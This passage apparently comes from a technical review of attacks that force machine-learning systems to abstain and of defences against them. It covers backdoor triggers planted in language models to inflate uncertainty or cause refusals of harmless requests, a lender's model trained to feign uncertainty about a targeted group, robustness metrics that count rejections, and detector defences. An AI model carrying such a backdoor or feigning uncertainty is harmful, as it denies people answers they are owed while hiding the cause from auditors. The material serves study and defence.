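Language models are also vulnerable. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions so that a trigger spread probability across the answers without changing the top answer. They report success rates of 100% in most settings, but they counted any increase in uncertainty as a success, so the figure does not measure how many answers would fall below a rejection threshold. Fine-tuning one of the models on another 2,000 clean questions did not reduce the success rate.

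Planted caution may be especially hard to remove because it resembles caution that the designer wants. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that backdoors causing a language model to refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress than other backdoors, and suggests that these backdoors may reuse the mechanisms behind legitimate refusals.

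The trigger can get into a person's input without their knowledge. Lorenz and colleagues imagine an attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign, so that every passing car with the poisoned model hands control back to its driver. In another example, the attacker hides a trigger in a popular software library. An app store's malware scanner then abstains on every app that uses the library, and human reviewers have to check them all. Zeng and colleagues tested a trigger that replaced "Answer:" with "The answer is", which a user could type by chance.

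### A lender that trains its model to be unsure

A model's owner can plant abstention without a trigger. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to give uncertain predictions for that group, then cites the uncertainty when it withholds a decision. Long reviews and extra requirements drive the applicants away, while regulators see few outright refusals.

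These applicants submit ordinary, truthful applications, whereas a test-time attack has to alter each input. The lender can define the group by any features the model uses. Defences that clean or screen inputs do not work here because there is no perturbation to remove.

Rabanser and colleagues call their version of this attack Mirage. The lender first trains and calibrates a normal model, then fine-tunes it with a different loss for the targeted group:

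loss(x, y) = −log f_y(x) if x is outside the group

loss(x, y) = KL(f(x) ‖ t) if x is in the group

Here f(x) is the model's vector of class probabilities, f_y(x) is the probability it gives the true class y, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With C classes, the target distribution t assigns probability ε + (1 − ε)/C to the true class and (1 − ε)/C to every other class. Here ε is the extra probability that keeps the true class the most likely, not a perturbation budget.

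With two classes and ε = 0.2, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. A lender that requires 80% confidence would abstain on nearly everyone in the group, but could still tell from the top class who was likely to repay.

Rabanser and colleagues prove that the owner can do this without affecting anyone else. They show that for any feed-forward network and a region defined by upper and lower limits on chosen features, such as age and credit score, another network exists that gives the same logits outside the region and adds a fixed non-negative amount to each logit inside it. They construct this network by adding neurons that respond only when the features are within the limits, and connecting these neurons to the outputs.

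Such a network is continuous, so in the construction the change builds up gradually over a narrow strip at the edge of the region. The owner can make this strip as thin as necessary. The theorem also doesn't guarantee accuracy inside the region. Suppose an applicant's logits are 4 for "repay" and 0 for "default", which gives a confidence of 98%. Adding 3.6 to the "default" logit lowers the confidence to 60% without changing the label. If another applicant's logits are 2 and 0, the same addition changes the label to "default". Mirage avoids this problem by training on the true label of each example.

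In the experiments, models sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories and estimated age from images of faces. Using tabular data, models also predicted whether borrowers would repay and whether people earned more than $50,000. Calibration error in the table is the expected calibration error, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy in group, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
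|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | willow trees | 1.0% | 91.98%, 92.15% | 0.066, 0.182 |
| UTKFace | white men | 22.9% | 61.68%, 61.75% | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Credit | under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.61%, 93.73% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Adult | married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.32%, 76.25% | 0.011, 0.023 |

Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation. On the credit data, the targeted group's confidence scores overlapped with other applicants' scores by only 12%, so a threshold could separate most of the group from the rest.

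### Checking whether the uncertainty is genuine

Mirage makes the model detectably underconfident about the borrowers it targets. For example, the model might be correct for about 94% of them but report only about 60% confidence. An auditor with full access to the model could easily measure this gap, but a lender may want to keep the model secret. The lender could also show the auditor a well-calibrated model while using another, or invent the confidence scores.

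Confidential Guardian, the check that Rabanser and colleagues propose, addresses these problems with zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The audit works as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model cryptographically, so that it can't later substitute another one unnoticed.
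2. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of examples with known outcomes.
3. For each example, the lender proves that the committed model produced the stated class probabilities.
4. The protocol sorts the predictions into bins by confidence. It keeps hidden totals of the number of predictions, their confidence and how many were correct.
5. The lender proves whether the gap between accuracy and average confidence is within a public tolerance α in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

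This ties the result to the committed model. To show that it also deployed that model, the lender would have to prove each applicant's decision against the same commitment.

Checking each bin matters because an average can hide large errors in a small group. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an expected calibration error of 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the application. At 0.03, a test of that average would be wrong on all four datasets in the table, because the unmanipulated image models would fail and the manipulated credit and income models would pass. The bins that Mirage targeted had much larger errors: 0.58 for CIFAR-100, 0.33 for UTKFace, 0.11 for the credit data and 0.09 for the income data.

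The average may overstate how visible a careful attack would be. Willow trees make up 1% of the CIFAR-100 data, so changing their scores alone could not raise the expected calibration error by more than 0.02. The error rose by 0.116, so fine-tuning also changed the model's confidence on other images. An owner who corrected this side effect would raise the error less.

Bins can also hide a group if they contain many other people about whom the model is genuinely unsure. Suppose a bin holds 100 targeted applicants and 900 others, all with 60% confidence. If the model is right about 94% of the targeted applicants and 60% of the others, its accuracy in the bin is 63.4%, only 3.4 percentage points above its confidence.

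The lender can also make detection harder by raising ε, but this weakens the attack. On the credit data, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the error in the targeted bin from 0.114 to 0.042. It also increased the overlap between the group's confidence scores and everyone else's from 12% to 49%, so a threshold would miss more of the group or reject more people outside it.

The audit depends most on the reference data. If the data leave out the targeted group, the auditor compares confidence with accuracy only for people the lender treats normally. When Rabanser and colleagues removed growing shares of the targeted group from the reference data, detection became less reliable on every dataset. Even with the whole group missing, the models remained slightly underconfident, probably because the attack also affected similar examples outside the group. But such a small effect is easy to mistake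 for ordinary miscalibration.

An auditor therefore has to include groups that a lender might target without knowing which ones it chose. A sample of 9,000 typical borrowers would contain only about 194 from the credit group in the table, and a narrower group might not appear. The protocol can also use hidden reference data supplied by the lender, but a dishonest lender could then leave out the group it targeted. Rabanser and colleagues recommend this version only where the auditor can trust the provider's data to be representative.

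The proof's running time and communication limit how many examples an auditor can test. The proof takes 0.42 seconds per example for the credit model, or about an hour for 9,000 borrowers. For the face model, it takes an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. Testing all 4,741 reference faces one after another would take about 18 days.

A failed audit calls for investigation but doesn't prove manipulation, because models can be miscalibrated by accident. Passing doesn't prove good faith either. Rabanser and colleagues note that an owner could lower confidence by corrupting the training data with wrong labels or noisy features. If this made the model less accurate for the group, its low confidence would be justified, and the calibration test might not detect the corruption. But the lender would then be worse at predicting which members of the group would repay,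 and an auditor could notice this by comparing accuracy between groups.

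## Measuring robustness when rejection has a cost

A selective classifier can seem very robust or very fragile, depending on whether its tests count rejections as errors. Most early tests did not count rejecting an altered input as an error, so a system could reject nearly every slightly changed image and still score well.

### Two ways to count a rejection

Standard robust error is the share of inputs on which an attacker with budget ε can prevent a correct answer. For a classifier f and an input x with true label y, it is

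R(f) = E[max 1{f(x′) ≠ y}],

where the maximum covers every x′ within ε of x, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A rejection is not the label y, so it counts as an error.

Robust error with detection is more lenient:

R_det(f) = E[max(1{f(x) ≠ y}, max 1{f(x′) is neither y nor a rejection})].

Here the system fails if it rejects or mislabels the original input, or if an attacker can alter the input so that the system accepts and mislabels it. Rejecting an altered copy never counts as an error, however small the alteration.

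The table applies both measures to five invented images, with a budget of 8/255. The distances are in units of 1/255.

| Image | Smallest change that causes a rejection | Smallest change that causes an accepted error | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | over 8 | over 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | over 8 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | over 8 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
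| E | 0 (rejected unaltered) | over 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 80% | 40% |

The two measures differ on images B and C, where the attacker can force an abstention but not a wrong answer. Robust error with detection counts image C as a success, even though a change of one brightness level is enough to make the system reject it. A system that answered every original photograph correctly and rejected every altered copy would have a robust error with detection of zero and a standard robust error of 100%.

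### Why rejecting altered inputs counted as success

In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) penalise a classifier for abstaining on natural inputs but not on adversarial ones, because they consider a refusal usually much better than a wrong answer. For example, a medical system that detects a possible attack can request more tests, and a self-driving car can stop or ask a person to take over.

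This argument compares a refusal with a wrong answer, which is the right comparison if the attacker wants a wrong answer. But a forced abstention replaces a correct answer.

The same assumption shaped how researchers trained their systems. Laidlaw and Feizi's method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), gives the network an extra output class that means "abstain". One of its training losses for an adversarial example is

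−log(p_y + p_a),

where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_a is the probability of abstaining. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and abstention zero has a loss of 0.105. If the two probabilities are swapped, the loss is the same, so this part of the training gives the network no reason to prefer a correct answer to a refusal.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) note in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that even the best adversarially trained classifiers had difficulty exceeding 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Allowing classifiers to reject inputs seemed to make the task easier. For example, *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2022) trains a network to correct its own confidence so that it better reflects the probability given to the true class, then rejects inputs whose corrected confidence is low.

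ATRO, the adversarial training method of Kato and colleagues, penalizes rejection in its formal objective. For each input, the objective takes the worst loss the attacker can cause, where an accepted error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. These losses are the same whether or not the input is altered. However, Chen and colleagues also place ATRO among the work that does not penalize rejecting altered inputs.

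Kato and colleagues also reported rejection rates under attack. A SelectiveNet trained normally on CIFAR-10 rejected 22.8% of unaltered images and 49.3% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. With ATRO, the rates were 20.8% and 28.3%. These attacks were designed to make the network choose a particular wrong class, so an attacker who wanted rejections could probably have caused more.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

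Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, a defense that only has to detect adversarial examples can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as one that has to label them correctly.

The proof turns a system that can reject into one that always answers. When the new classifier receives an input z, it does the following:

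1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the original system is robust at distance ε on a clean input x with label y. This means that it labels x as y, and that it either labels any other input within ε of x as y or rejects it. An attacker now changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z.

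If the system accepts z, its label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If the system rejects z, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search might find a different accepted input, w, but w is within ε/2 of z and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x and its label must also be y. The new classifier is therefore correct in both cases.

This argument applies to every input on which the original system is robust, so the new classifier's standard robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the original system's robust error with detection at ε.

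A one-dimensional example shows why the budget is halved. Suppose ε is 1 and the clean input is at 0. The system accepts inputs within 0.01 of 0 and rejects all others up to a distance of 1. If the attacker moves the input to 0.4, the search covers −0.1 to 0.9 and finds the accepted region. If the attacker moves it to 0.6, the search covers 0.1 to 1.1, so it misses that region and may find an input of another class just beyond 1.

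For a neural network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem, so the construction is not a practical defence. An approximate search could fail to find an accepted input, but where the original system is robust, any accepted input it did find would have the correct label. On other inputs, the search could do harm. For example, if the original system correctly rejects a mailbox that is close to an accepted picture of a stop sign, the new classifier labels the mailbox as a stop sign.

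The result means that many forced abstentions are avoidable in principle. If a system is robust at ε in the lenient sense, an input altered by at most ε/2 still contains enough information to recover the correct label. The system abstains because it can't do the search needed to find that label.

The result can also be used to estimate how much forced abstention is missing from a high robustness score. Tramèr imagines a CIFAR-10 defence with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, at a time when the best classifiers had about 79% standard robust accuracy at 4/255. If the defence never rejected those 90% of images after a change of up to 4/255, it would also be a classifier with 90% standard robust accuracy at 4/255. Unless its standard robust accuracy at 4/255 is above 79%, an attacker must be able to force it to abstain on at least 11% of images with a change of at most 4/255.

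### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For each one, Tramèr estimated the lowest robust accuracy with detection that its reported results implied. The estimate started at 100% and subtracted the error rate on clean inputs, the share of clean inputs rejected and the share of attacks missed. Tramèr then compared it with the best known classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget.

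For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 claimed 75% robust accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at 1.45. The results for the Mahalanobis detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* implied at least 81% at 20/255, while the best classifier had 59% at 10/255. A detector of attacks on handwritten digits claimed at least 74% at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

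Such a comparison can't prove a claim false, because the detector might contain a breakthrough. But none of the papers claimed one, and most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Later attacks broke several of the detectors.

Systems with mathematical guarantees fit the predicted factor of two closely. A certified detector had 37% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, compared with 39% robust accuracy for a certified classifier at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the detector had 32% at 16/255 and the classifier had 33% at 8/255.

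Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε in the lenient sense by rejecting every input within ε/2 of a boundary between classes. However, if a clean image is just over ε/2 from a boundary, an attacker can force this detector to abstain with a tiny change that moves the image into the rejection region.

### Charging more for small changes

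Chen and colleagues propose penalizing a system for rejecting altered inputs, with the largest penalties for the smallest changes. They argue that a system should be able to classify a slightly altered input correctly, while rejection may be the best option after a large change. Jiefeng Chen, the first author, also led the 2020 work that introduced inlier attacks.

A rejection loss ℓ(r) sets the cost of rejecting an input that the attacker has moved by a distance r. They use two kinds:

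- The step loss is 1 if r is at most α₀ε and 0 otherwise. The number α₀, between 0 and 1, sets how large a change must be before the system may reject it for free.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls gradually from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 at the full budget. A higher power t makes it fall faster.

With a budget of 8/255, rejecting an image altered by 2/255 has a ramp loss of 0.75 if t = 1 and 0.32 if t = 4.

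The total robust loss is the average of the worst loss that the attacker can cause on each input:

L(f) = E[max(1{f(x′) is an accepted error}, 1{f(x′) is a rejection} · ℓ(r))],

where the maximum again covers every x′ within ε of x, and r is the distance from x to x′. An input costs 1 if the attacker can cause an accepted error anywhere within the budget. Otherwise, its cost depends on the smallest change that causes a rejection, because smaller changes never cost less.

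For the five images above, the ramp loss with t = 1 gives costs of 0, 0.25, 0.875, 1 and 1, so the total robust loss, which is their average, is 0.625. A step loss that penalizes rejection for changes of up to 2/255 gives costs of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.6.

Different operators will want different rejection losses, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, they calculate the share of inputs on which the attacker can cause either

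- a rejection or a wrong answer with a change of at most αε, or
- an accepted error with a change of at most ε.

This is the curve of robust error, and subtracting it from 1 gives the robustness curve. It equals robust error with detection at α = 0 and standard robust error at α = 1. In the five-image example, the curve starts at 40%, rises to 60% at α = 1/8, when the attacker can force a rejection of image C, and reaches 80% at α = 3/4, when image B becomes vulnerable too.

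The curve's rise from α = 0 to any other point is the share of inputs that the attacker can force the system to reject with a change of that size but can't turn into accepted errors. This rise is a direct lower bound on forced abstention, which AUROC doesn't provide. It can underestimate forced abstention because it excludes inputs that the attacker can turn into either rejections or accepted errors.

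Chen and colleagues prove that the total robust loss can be calculated from the curve of robust error alone, for any rejection loss that starts at 1, never rises and reaches 0 at the full budget. For the step loss, the total is the height of the curve at α₀. For the ramp loss with t = 1, it is the area under the curve, which is 0.625 in the example and matches the direct calculation.

### A reject option that helps

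A reject option can still be useful when rejection has a cost. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a classifier that always answers makes no mistakes on clean inputs, and every clean input is at least 3ε/4 from the nearest boundary between classes. They then add a reject option that refuses any input within δε of a boundary, with δ = 1/4.

With ε = 8/255, the clean inputs are at least 6/255 from a boundary and the rejection region extends 2/255 on either side of it. Take an input at exactly 6/255:

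- The attacker needs a change of about 4/255 to force an abstention, because the input only has to reach the edge of the rejection region.
- Without the reject option, a change of just over 6/255 would cause a wrong answer.
- With the reject option, the attacker needs more than 8/255 to cause an accepted error, because the input has to cross the whole region. This is over the budget.

The system therefore answers correctly after any change smaller than 4/255, and after larger changes it either answers correctly or abstains. With a step loss that penalizes rejection only when the change is below half the budget, the system's total robust loss is zero. The original classifier's loss is the share of inputs within 8/255 of a boundary, which could be large.

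The three distances follow the same pattern as the budgets in the linear model, with the reject option making it easier to force an abstention and harder to cause an accepted error. Which effect matters more depends on the data and the rejection loss. Suppose 20% of inputs are 7/255 from a boundary, 50% are 9/255 from one and the rest are more than 10/255 from one. The original classifier has an average loss of 0.20. With the reject option, the attacker can force the first group to abstain with a change of 5/255 and the second with 7/255. A ramp loss with t = 1 assigns these abstentions losses of 0.375 and 0.125, so the average loss is about 0.14. If every forced abstention had the same loss as a wrong answer, the average would be 0.70.

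Chen and colleagues prove a general limit for two classes. At any point α, the curve for the system with the reject option is no higher than the original classifier's standard robust error at a budget of

max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε).

Increasing δ lowers the second term (accepted errors) but raises the first (forced abstentions). They also show that, on some data, no system can do better than this limit. Setting α = 0 and δ = 1/2 gives Tramèr's converse result, which counts only accepted errors and rejections of clean inputs.

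### A classifier that rejects almost any attacked digit

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) shows how much the old measure could miss. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) introduced it in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* to help a classifier reject attacks unlike those it met in training. CCAT teaches a network to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject altered images, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches it to stay confident in the true class for every perturbation within the budget.

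During training, CCAT looks for perturbations that raise the confidence in a wrong class. For a perturbation whose largest pixel change is r, it calculates

λ = (1 − r/ε)^ρ

and trains the network to give the true class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K, where K is the number of classes. Each of the other classes has a target of (1 − λ)/K.

The usual setting, ρ = 10, makes the target fall quickly. With ten classes and a training budget of 0.3, the target for the true class is 100% for an unaltered digit, 55% after a change of 0.02 and 12% after a change of 0.1. Stutz and colleagues intended this steep fall because it makes the network's predictions almost uniform at the edge of the budget and helps keep them that way for larger changes.

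Chen and colleagues tested CCAT on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an attack budget of 0.4. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and scored 75.50% on the old measure, robust accuracy with detection. Three of the methods they compared it with also used a confidence score to reject inputs, and all three scored 0% on that measure at this budget.

But for 99.30% of the test digits, an attacker could make CCAT reject the image with a change of at most 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 256. Counting rejections of changes this small as errors raised CCAT's total robust loss from 0.245 to 0.994, almost as bad as the 1.000 of the other three.

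The steep training target is a likely reason. If a network learns to lose half its confidence after a small change, an attacker can easily push an image below the threshold. This doesn't fully explain the result, because CCAT lowers the target only for the perturbations that its training attack finds, not for every change of the same size.

CCAT was also less resistant to accepted errors than it had seemed. Chen and colleagues attacked it by trying to raise the confidence of each wrong class in turn, using several step sizes. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy with detection was 27.7% under this attack and 43.7% under the attack that Stutz and colleagues had designed.

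### Rejecting inputs whose neighbours disagree

Chen and colleagues' own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), is a practical version of the rule in the δ = 1/4 example. It needs a classifier that already has some robustness, usually from adversarial training. For each input x, it works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on x and record the predicted class.
2. Use PGD to look for a nearby input, T(x), that makes this class as unlikely as possible. It must be within a small distance of x called the consistency radius.
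3. Run the classifier on T(x). If the prediction is the same, return it. If not, reject x.

CPR therefore runs its own attack on each input before deciding whether to answer. It rejects inputs near a decision boundary because a small change can alter their predicted label. Laidlaw and Feizi had already tried the same rule as a baseline for CARL. CARL had lower natural and adversarial error than this baseline, but they did not penalize rejecting altered inputs.

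The designer chooses the consistency radius based on its effect on clean inputs. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, so that CPR rejected about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. Each decision took ten PGD steps, so it was much slower than an ordinary prediction. CPR does not recognise unfamiliar classes, so OOD detectors need their own defences.

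To measure the robustness curve, an evaluator needs two attacks on each image. The outer attack looks for an accepted error anywhere within the full budget. Against CPR, it has to find an input x′ where the classifier gives the same wrong label to both x′ and T(x′). The inner attack looks for a rejection within αε, so it is a direct test of forced abstention. Chen and colleagues used three inner attacks against CPR:

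- The low-confidence attack lowers the classifier's top probability at x′. If the classifier is barely confident there, CPR's own search will probably find a neighbour with a different label.
- The consistent low-confidence attack lowers the top probability at both x′ and T(x′).
- The prediction-disagreement attack looks for an x′ where some class has a high probability at x′ but a low probability at T(x′). It tries every class and keeps the best result.

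The last two attacks need a gradient through T, which is a search procedure and has no simple gradient. They run the actual search when evaluating an input, but use the approximation T(x) = x when calculating the gradient. Each attack took 200 steps from several starting points, and an image counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded.

With an adversarially trained MNIST classifier and the full budget of 0.3, CPR seemed to answer 65.8% of digits correctly throughout under the prediction-disagreement attack, but only 12.3% under the consistent low-confidence attack. A researcher who ran only the first attack would have greatly underestimated forced abstention.

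The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, where lower is better. In the first results column, rejecting an altered image adds no loss. In the next two, rejecting an image adds the full loss if it was altered by no more than 0.4/255 and 1.6/255, respectively. The last column uses the ramp loss with t = 1. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack.

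| Method | Free | Up to 0.4/255 | Up to 1.6/255 | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Coupled rejection metrics | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.464 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.457 |

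CCAT's loss rises from 0.723 to 1.000 as soon as rejecting slightly perturbed images is penalized. An attacker can therefore force it to abstain on at least 27.7% of images with a change of less than half a brightness level. The loss is also 1.000 at 1.6/255, so restricting the attacker to whole brightness levels does not make the attack much harder.

The loss hardly changes for the adversarially trained classifiers. With a confidence threshold, it rises from 0.500 to 0.501, a difference of one image out of the 1,000 tested. With TRADES and CPR, it stays at 0.429. Small changes to an image can't force many extra abstentions from these systems, because adversarial training has made their predictions stable near each image.

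A loss of 0.429 is still high. TRADES with CPR rejected 9.57% of clean images and was right on 86.30% of the rest, so it rejected or misclassified about 22% of clean images even with no attacker present. Most of the remaining loss comes from misclassified images that the model accepts. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the loss rises to 0.781 even when rejecting altered images carries no penalty.

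### When large changes also matter

CPR does much worse when rejecting large changes is penalized. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, a TRADES classifier without a reject option had a standard robust accuracy of 89.3%. Adding CPR raised this to 95.8% when rejecting an altered digit did not count as an error. When every rejection counted as an error, the strongest inner attack reduced it to 0.4%. So the attacker could force CPR to abstain on at least 95.4% of digits.

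The digits' distances from the decision boundaries explain this result. At a budget of 0.4, attacks changed the TRADES classifier's answer on every test digit, so every digit was within 0.4 of a boundary. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can therefore move any digit to within 0.1 of a boundary. The consistency radius was also 0.1, so CPR rejects the digit there.

The ramp loss with t = 1 partly captures this problem. On MNIST, TRADES with CPR has a loss of 0.292, compared with 0.095 for TRADES with a simple confidence threshold. The tradeoff is milder on CIFAR-10. TRADES has a robust accuracy of 48.7% without a reject option. With CPR, its robust accuracy is 57.1% if rejecting altered images is not penalized, and at most 45.9% if every rejection counts as an error.

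These results leave open whether the cost of rejection should depend on the size of the perturbation. Rejecting an image is easier to justify when the perturbation is large, but it may do just as much harm. If a car stops in traffic because it can't read a stop sign, the delay is the same whether the attacker changed each pixel by 1/255 or by 8/255. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cost could also depend on the input, but leave such losses to future work.

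A fixed cost, as in ATRO's objective, reflects this harm more directly. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the five images have costs of 0, 0.2, 0.2, 1 and 0.2, an average of 0.32. But images B and C have the same cost, although image C is much easier to attack. An operator could estimate the harm with a fixed cost and use the robustness curve to see how large a change the attacker needs.

### Later work

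Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, ask whether training can minimise such a fixed-cost loss. The loss jumps between a few values, so its gradient gives no useful direction. Designers therefore train on a smoother substitute, often a convex one so that training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Shah and colleagues prove that, for two-class linear classifiers with a confidence threshold, no convex substitute is reliable, because training can minimise it without minimising the real loss.

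An example shows the difficulty. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class +1 with probability 0.8, and that a rejection costs 0.2. There are three places where the classifier could put their score:

- If the score is so far above the threshold that an attacker can't bring it down, the system always answers +1. It is wrong 20% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.2.
- If the score is deep inside the rejection region, the system always rejects, and the loss is again 0.2.
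- If the score is close to the threshold, an attacker can force an abstention when the true class is +1 and an accepted error when it is −1. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.36.

The system should therefore keep its score well away from the threshold, whether it answers or rejects, and the best score jumps from one region to the other as the probability passes 0.8. The score that minimizes a convex loss changes gradually with the probability, so for some probabilities it falls in the vulnerable zone near the threshold.

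Shah and colleagues suggested two non-convex losses, checked numerically that both meet the conditions for a reliable substitute, and tested them on synthetic data. ATRO trains on a convex loss, but it learns a separate rejection function, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) keep the old measure but try to get more from the reject option by combining it with transduction, which lets the system learn from the unlabeled test inputs, including the attacked ones. They apply Tramèr's converse construction with a smaller radius and reject any input within ε/3 of a boundary. In theory, if the classes are far enough apart for transduction alone to withstand a budget of ε, the combination can withstand 3ε. But the procedure may fail to find a classifier that meets its conditions.

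Palumbo and colleagues' practical version had 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier classifier. But they still count rejecting an altered input as a success, while the earlier classifier had to label every image. The 73.9% therefore includes any images that an attacker could force the system to reject, and the score alone doesn't show how many there were.

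## Training and certifying detectors against false rejection

CPR makes a classifier's predictions more stable, but an out-of-distribution detector uses a separate score, which needs its own defence. Most defences for these detectors aim to stop both inlier and outlier attacks, and many papers report a single figure for both. That figure can improve because a detector catches more disguised outliers, even if it still wrongly rejects attacked stop signs.

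### Training on perturbed inliers and outliers

ALOE (Adversarial Learning with inlier and Outlier Exposure) is the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed alongside the first inlier attacks. It trains a classifier on labelled images x and on unrelated images v from a large web collection, and perturbs both:

minimise E[max −log p_y(x + δ)] + λ · E[max ℓ(v + δ)]

Here p_y is the probability of the true class, and ℓ is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the network's output. Each maximum is over all perturbations within the budget. The value of λ was 0.5. At every training step, PGD searches for perturbations that make the two losses large, and the optimiser then updates the network's weights to reduce the losses.

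The first term protects ordinary inputs. If the largest value of −log p_y around an image is below 0.105, the true class keeps a probability above 0.9 after every permitted change, so an attacker cannot change the label or force an abstention at a threshold of 0.9. The second term keeps confidence low around outliers.

Two variants help separate the effects. ADV is ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs inliers and uses no outliers. AOE also perturbs inliers but adds unperturbed outliers. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, under attacks that perturbed both inliers and outliers.

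| Training | Clean AUROC | AUROC at 1/255 | AUROC at 4/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 | 1.48 | 94.59 |
| ADV | 87.23 | 66.73 | 48.02 | 92.97 |
| AOE | 97.76 | 78.39 | 59.16 | 93.35 |
| ALOE | 98.34 | 91.26 | 75.52 | 93.89 |

ALOE raised AUROC under attack from 25.13% to 91.26% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from perturbing the inliers during training. AOE, which differs from outlier exposure only in doing this, had an AUROC 53 points higher. Perturbing the outliers as well added another 13 points. However, 1/255 is a very small budget, and ALOE's AUROC was much lower at 4/255.

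Chen and colleagues report no AUROC for attacks on inliers alone, but their figures bound it. Leaving the outliers unaltered makes the detector's task easier if the outlier attack works as intended, so ALOE's AUROC under an inlier-only attack at 1/255 should lie between 91.26% and 98.34%.

A high AUROC does not rule out false rejection. Suppose an attacker lowers every stop sign's score to just below the rejection threshold, while every outlier scores lower still. The detector then rejects every sign, although its AUROC is 100%. A very low AUROC under attack can prove that a detector rejects ordinary inputs, as it did for the undefended detectors, but a high one shows only that a better threshold may exist.

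An operator who expects attacks could look for that threshold by calibrating on attacked images. If the threshold accepts 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at 1/255, ALOE also accepts 53.99% of attacked outliers, compared with 88.91% for AOE and 99.99% for outlier exposure. ALOE does much better on traffic signs. With a threshold that accepts 95% of attacked signs, it accepts only 0.66% of attacked outliers at 1/255 and 16.10% at 4/255. The operator has to guess the attacker's budget in advance, and a stronger attack than expected would cause more rejections.

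### Earlier defences under stronger attacks

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested ALOE and other defences using end-to-end PGD with a budget of 8/255. This attack follows the gradient of the detector's score back to the pixels.

Some earlier evaluations attacked only the classifier, including the evaluation of OSAD, an open-set defence that adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained network and teaches it to reconstruct clean images. OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% under attacks on the classifier and 54.4% under attacks on the detector.

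The next table shows AUROC in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD image datasets. The first five rows use maximum softmax probability as the score. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is a variant designed to lose less accuracy on clean images. The last row is the paper's own defence.

| Defence | Clean | Inliers attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
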